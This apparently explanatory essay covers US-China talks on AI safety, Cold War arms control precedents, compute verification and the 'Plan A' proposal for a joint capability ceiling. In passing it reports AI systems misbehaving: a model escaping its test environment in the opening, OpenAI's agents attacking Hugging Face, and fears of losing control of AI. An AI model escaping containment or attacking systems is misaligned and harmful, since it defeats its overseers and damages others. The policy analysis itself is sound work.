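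The safety case for separation is much stronger for some layers of AI development than for others. Keeping chips from a rival can delay a dangerous model, though it also pushes the rival to make its own chips. Withholding a warning that a model has escaped its test environment brings no such delay and leaves the rival more likely to repeat an accident that could harm both countries.

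## Can the United States and China cooperate on AI safety while competing?

The United States and China already cooperate on AI safety, but only where doing so requires them to give up almost nothing. By December 2026 both governments had said in writing that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials would meet to discuss AI, and that they would open a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of this obliges either country to slow its AI development or admit inspectors. It is harder to say whether the two rivals could agree to limits that required them to give something up, and how each would know that the other was complying.

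### What the two governments put in writing

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

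In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The sentence that both governments published covers only the decision to use the weapons, although *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes it as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still interpret the radar data a president relies on, and neither side offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the commitment.

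The Geneva dialogue ended after Donald Trump returned to office. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming team to continue it but found them uninterested, because their approach to AI was "far more laissez-faire". Then Anthropic revealed Mythos, whose ability to break into computers alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel.

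China announced a new AI dialogue after that visit, but the two governments' accounts differed on other subjects. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the Chinese statements affirmed neither point. This is a good reason to treat one government's description of a meeting as unconfirmed until the other repeats it.

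The September agreement passes that test. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that, after the summit, both governments published almost the same two sentences, promising to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

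*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they spoke more warmly but put less in writing. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well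 beyond the Lima agreement, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

| Meeting | What both governments published about AI | What one side added |
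|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That they had exchanged views | Each listed its complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | | China announced a new AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The White House said both would call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment | Bessent said humans would stay involved in all military decisions that use AI |

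The incident channel is the most practical item on the list, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is unclear whether the US government would have to notify China if OpenAI's agents attacked a Chinese company as they attacked Hugging Face, or if they tried and failed.

### What worked in the Cold War

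Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the two leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline, a teleprinter link, proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

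The hotline needed no inspectors because neither side could gain much by cheating on it. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so each side would soon have noticed if the other had stopped answering. The hotline also did not reduce either side's arsenal.

In the early 1960s, the United States even shared some safety technology with the Soviet Union, giving it basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries gained if neither had an accidental explosion, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

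The Biological Weapons Convention went much worse. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed it in 1972 and promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on tainted meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

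Cheating on this treaty was easy to hide and seemed to offer an advantage. A vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant, and analysts can't tell them apart in satellite images. Inspection helped in the case of a treaty on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but many Americans suspected Soviet cheating, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side took its own instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty entered into force two years later.

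The data centres that train frontier AI models are as hard to hide as missile silos. In other ways AI is more like germs, because a spy can copy the models and the same chips can be used to design drugs or cyberattacks. Private companies own most of the chips, so governments would be making promises about equipment they do not run. AI also changes faster than any weapon the superpowers negotiated over. Their limit on nuclear tests took 16 years to come into force, and a limit on AI that took even two might apply to models that nobody used any more.

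AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that favours cooperation. A Soviet warhead threatened Americans because Soviet leaders might decide to use it, but a badly built AI might harm both the United States and China without anyone deciding to cause harm. Each country therefore has an interest in the other's safety work, as the United States and the Soviet Union each had in the locks that prevented unauthorised use of the other's weapons.

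### Safety work that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of sharing safety research with a rival: the work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use. They then examine four kinds of work for these dangers.

| Kind of work | A danger in sharing it | A way to reduce the danger |
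|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the methods in public and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols and standards | A government promotes rules that favour its own companies | Write down only what all sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses shared computers to build something dangerous | Share testing software instead of computing power |
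| Evaluations of models | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities also improve the model | Keep to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They judge the first two easier to share than the last two. Sharing evaluation methods is a problem because the techniques testers use can also help anyone who wants a more capable model. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for instance, testers try to get the best performance they can from it. Researchers discovered that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

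The September agreement lacks protocols. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident, how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it, and who should receive which details. American and Chinese officials could settle these points without discussing how either country's models work.

The study assesses the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research, so governments can't use it to determine which work is most worth sharing. The safest subjects may be safe partly because they matter little. The ratings are also the judgement of 22 researchers, most of whom work on AI safety or AI governance, and an intelligence agency might rate the same risks higher.

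American and Chinese researchers have cooperated more closely on AI than their governments have. They publish more AI research together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 Americans have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. So far, the two governments have coordinated on AI safety but have not collaborated.

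### What inspectors would have to check

If the two countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would have to know how many advanced chips the other had, which data centres they were in, and what they were being used for.

AI chips are easiest to count when they are new, because only a few factories can make them. Satellites can find large data centres, but their images cannot show whether the machines inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers. To find out, inspectors need devices attached to the chips, records that the operator cannot forge, or access to the building.

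Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a claim that someone has already made, so inspectors would not have to see everything. If a company declares that a training run used a certain amount of computing power, a good method would show whether this was true without revealing the model or the data. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution everybody had agreed on in advance.

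Methods like this for AI chips are at an early stage. They would have to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a second line of defence. Inspectors counting a data centre's chips might also learn about its security, which gives either country a fair reason to hesitate.

The method also depends on frontier AI continuing to need many chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat computing power as the main means of controlling AI, but they list how much of it AI will need in the future as an open research question. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they want an international halt. Their more modest proposal is an "Off Switch", the equipment, laws and institutions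 that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work if they ever chose to. People who oppose a halt could support this as a precaution. But Barnett and Scher themselves see a moderate risk that their preferred future would lock in a bad political order, because whoever controls such a switch has a great deal of power.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It tells a story year by year, with more than a dozen technical supplements. In the story, the American government makes only wise decisions and everyone else behaves realistically, which includes cheating when that benefits them.

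Alexander (2026), who wrote some of Plan A, summarises its agreement in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tell each other where all the existing ones are, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models there and selling them, but both countries set the same ceiling on how capable the models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the cleverest humans and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

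The agreement has to work even if each side tries hard to cheat. The forecasters think that customer records and the size of data centres would let inspectors find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to build a military AI, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan keeps moving partly for this reason and partly because agreements tend not to last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years.

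If the United States and China each hid the same percentage of their AI chips, China would be at greater risk, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. At 1.5 percent each, the secret American stock would equal about a tenth of China's entire stock. China would therefore need much better inspections than the United States to feel as safe.

Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and the American lead is four to eight months. If the United States began work on the technology only after a frightening incident, its lead would run out before the technology was ready.

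### Would either country sign?

The critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) disagree with one another almost as much as with the plan. Many think America would never agree, and the present administration certainly wouldn't. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The plan's supporters are counting on a different president, because in their scenario AI dominates the 2028 election and a bold policy follows in 2029.

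A new president would still face the plan's least attractive feature for Americans, which is that it turns a race the United States is winning into a draw. A leader would consider this a good bargain if they thought the winner would probably lose control of its AI, but a terrible one if they thought the winner would keep control and come out ahead. The plan avoids this disagreement by assuming that the American government is wise, and its idea of wisdom includes the fear of losing control.

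Others say China would refuse. Alexander answers that China also worries about losing control of AI, and that a side that is losing should welcome an enforced tie. This is reasonable, but it leaves out that Beijing, which guards its secrets closely, would have to accept American auditors inside Chinese chip factories and data centres. The plan also needs the cooperation of TSMC, which makes most of the world's best chips in Taiwan. Alexander treats Taiwan as one of several places that the two powers control tightly, but Beijing claims the island as its own territory and would probably turn any joint arrangement there into an argument about sovereignty.

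Chinese leaders may also think that waiting favors them. If they expect China to make good chips itself within ten years, they might prefer competing later to settling for a tie now.

Mowshowitz replies to both objections with "Not with that attitude" and asks the critics for an alternative. It is fair to ask this of anyone who accepts the danger, but asking doesn't make either country more likely to sign. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, also thinks it is unlikely to happen. He values it because carrying out part of it would still help, especially the inspections and openness at its core.

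The most important objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin, and says people have very different intuitions about whether superintelligence would be almost all-powerful. He thinks it wouldn't be. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose the plan. If Lee is right, two governments would be taking control of a major industry and monitoring every large computer in the world to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Progress in 2026 has weakened this objection, since AI now does a growing share of AI research, but it hasn't settled how much power a superintelligence would have.

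Some critics think the plan is too reckless. Nate Soares, of Barnett and Scher's institute, doubts that people working with AIs on alignment would reach the right answers, or would stop if the right answer was to give up on modern methods. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut frontier AI down altogether. Another worry is that chips would keep piling up while the ceiling held models back, so a country that broke out of the deal could advance very suddenly. To address this, the plan would leave each side able to destroy the other's computing power, a version of the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described.

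### Why there is no arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the history of the Cold War. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the superpowers. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can restrain. The two races intensify each other, and he thinks that easing the one between countries would give the companies less reason to behave like gangsters.

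In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. He mostly blames the United States, whose stated strategy is global dominance in AI and whose government has chosen not to regulate the technology. He quotes Anthropic's May policy paper, which urged Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Xi might reasonably conclude that the Americans would use such a lead against him. Because Taiwan's factories supply the chips behind the American advantage, Ferguson fears that China would then move first by asserting control over trade with Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there.

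He recommends détente, including a ban on spreading models as dangerous as Mythos. He explains that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until its missile forces had caught up, so the first agreements came only in the 1970s. He argues that China should instead negotiate now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. This may be good advice, but the precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union was also vulnerable in the 1950s and chose to build missiles rather than negotiate.

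Whether the weaker side would accept a limit depends on what the limit covers. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve America's advantage for as long as it lasted, so China would have little reason to accept it. A ceiling on capability, as in Plan A, would let China catch up and then hold both countries level. Ferguson does not describe his agreement in enough detail to show which it would resemble. The more immediate problem with the ban on spreading Mythos-level models is lack of time. Z.ai's open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attack tools by September, so diplomats would have had three months to stop it.

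### Does fear of a rival help or hinder?

Over the past three years, the United States and China have repeatedly talked while competing, so the race framing has not simply prevented cooperation. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and agreed the next month to hold AI talks with China. Its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

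Fear has also helped start talks. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the 2026 talks followed Mythos. In 1963 both sides feared a war, so they shared the aim of avoiding one. The alarm over Mythos was partly a shared fear too, because a tool that breaks into most computers threatens everyone who owns a computer. But Beijing also feared an American advantage. Shared fear of an accident tends to lead to hotlines and definitions of incidents. Fear of losing gives the side that is behind a reason to ask for limits, and the side that is ahead a reason to refuse them. Xi and Trump took roughly those positions in Shenzhen.

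The lapse of the Geneva talks is weaker evidence for the critics' case than it first appears. The incoming Trump team dropped the talks because it disliked regulating AI. Its officials often cited the race to justify that position, but they might have let the talks lapse anyway. The Biden administration was much keener on talking, but it did not obtain a limit on frontier AI either. Nobody has yet seen what the two governments would do if they both wanted an agreement that required significant concessions and had a reliable way to verify compliance.

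The evidence therefore counts against the claim that race framing stops rivals from cooperating at all. A weaker claim is still consistent with the evidence: that race framing makes rivals refuse any cooperation that might set them back in the race. The incident channel will test this weaker claim on a small scale, because a government that uses it must admit to its rival that one of its country's best models has misbehaved. American companies already publish some of their failures, as OpenAI did in September. The channel will be most useful if China reports failures that its companies would otherwise have kept secret.
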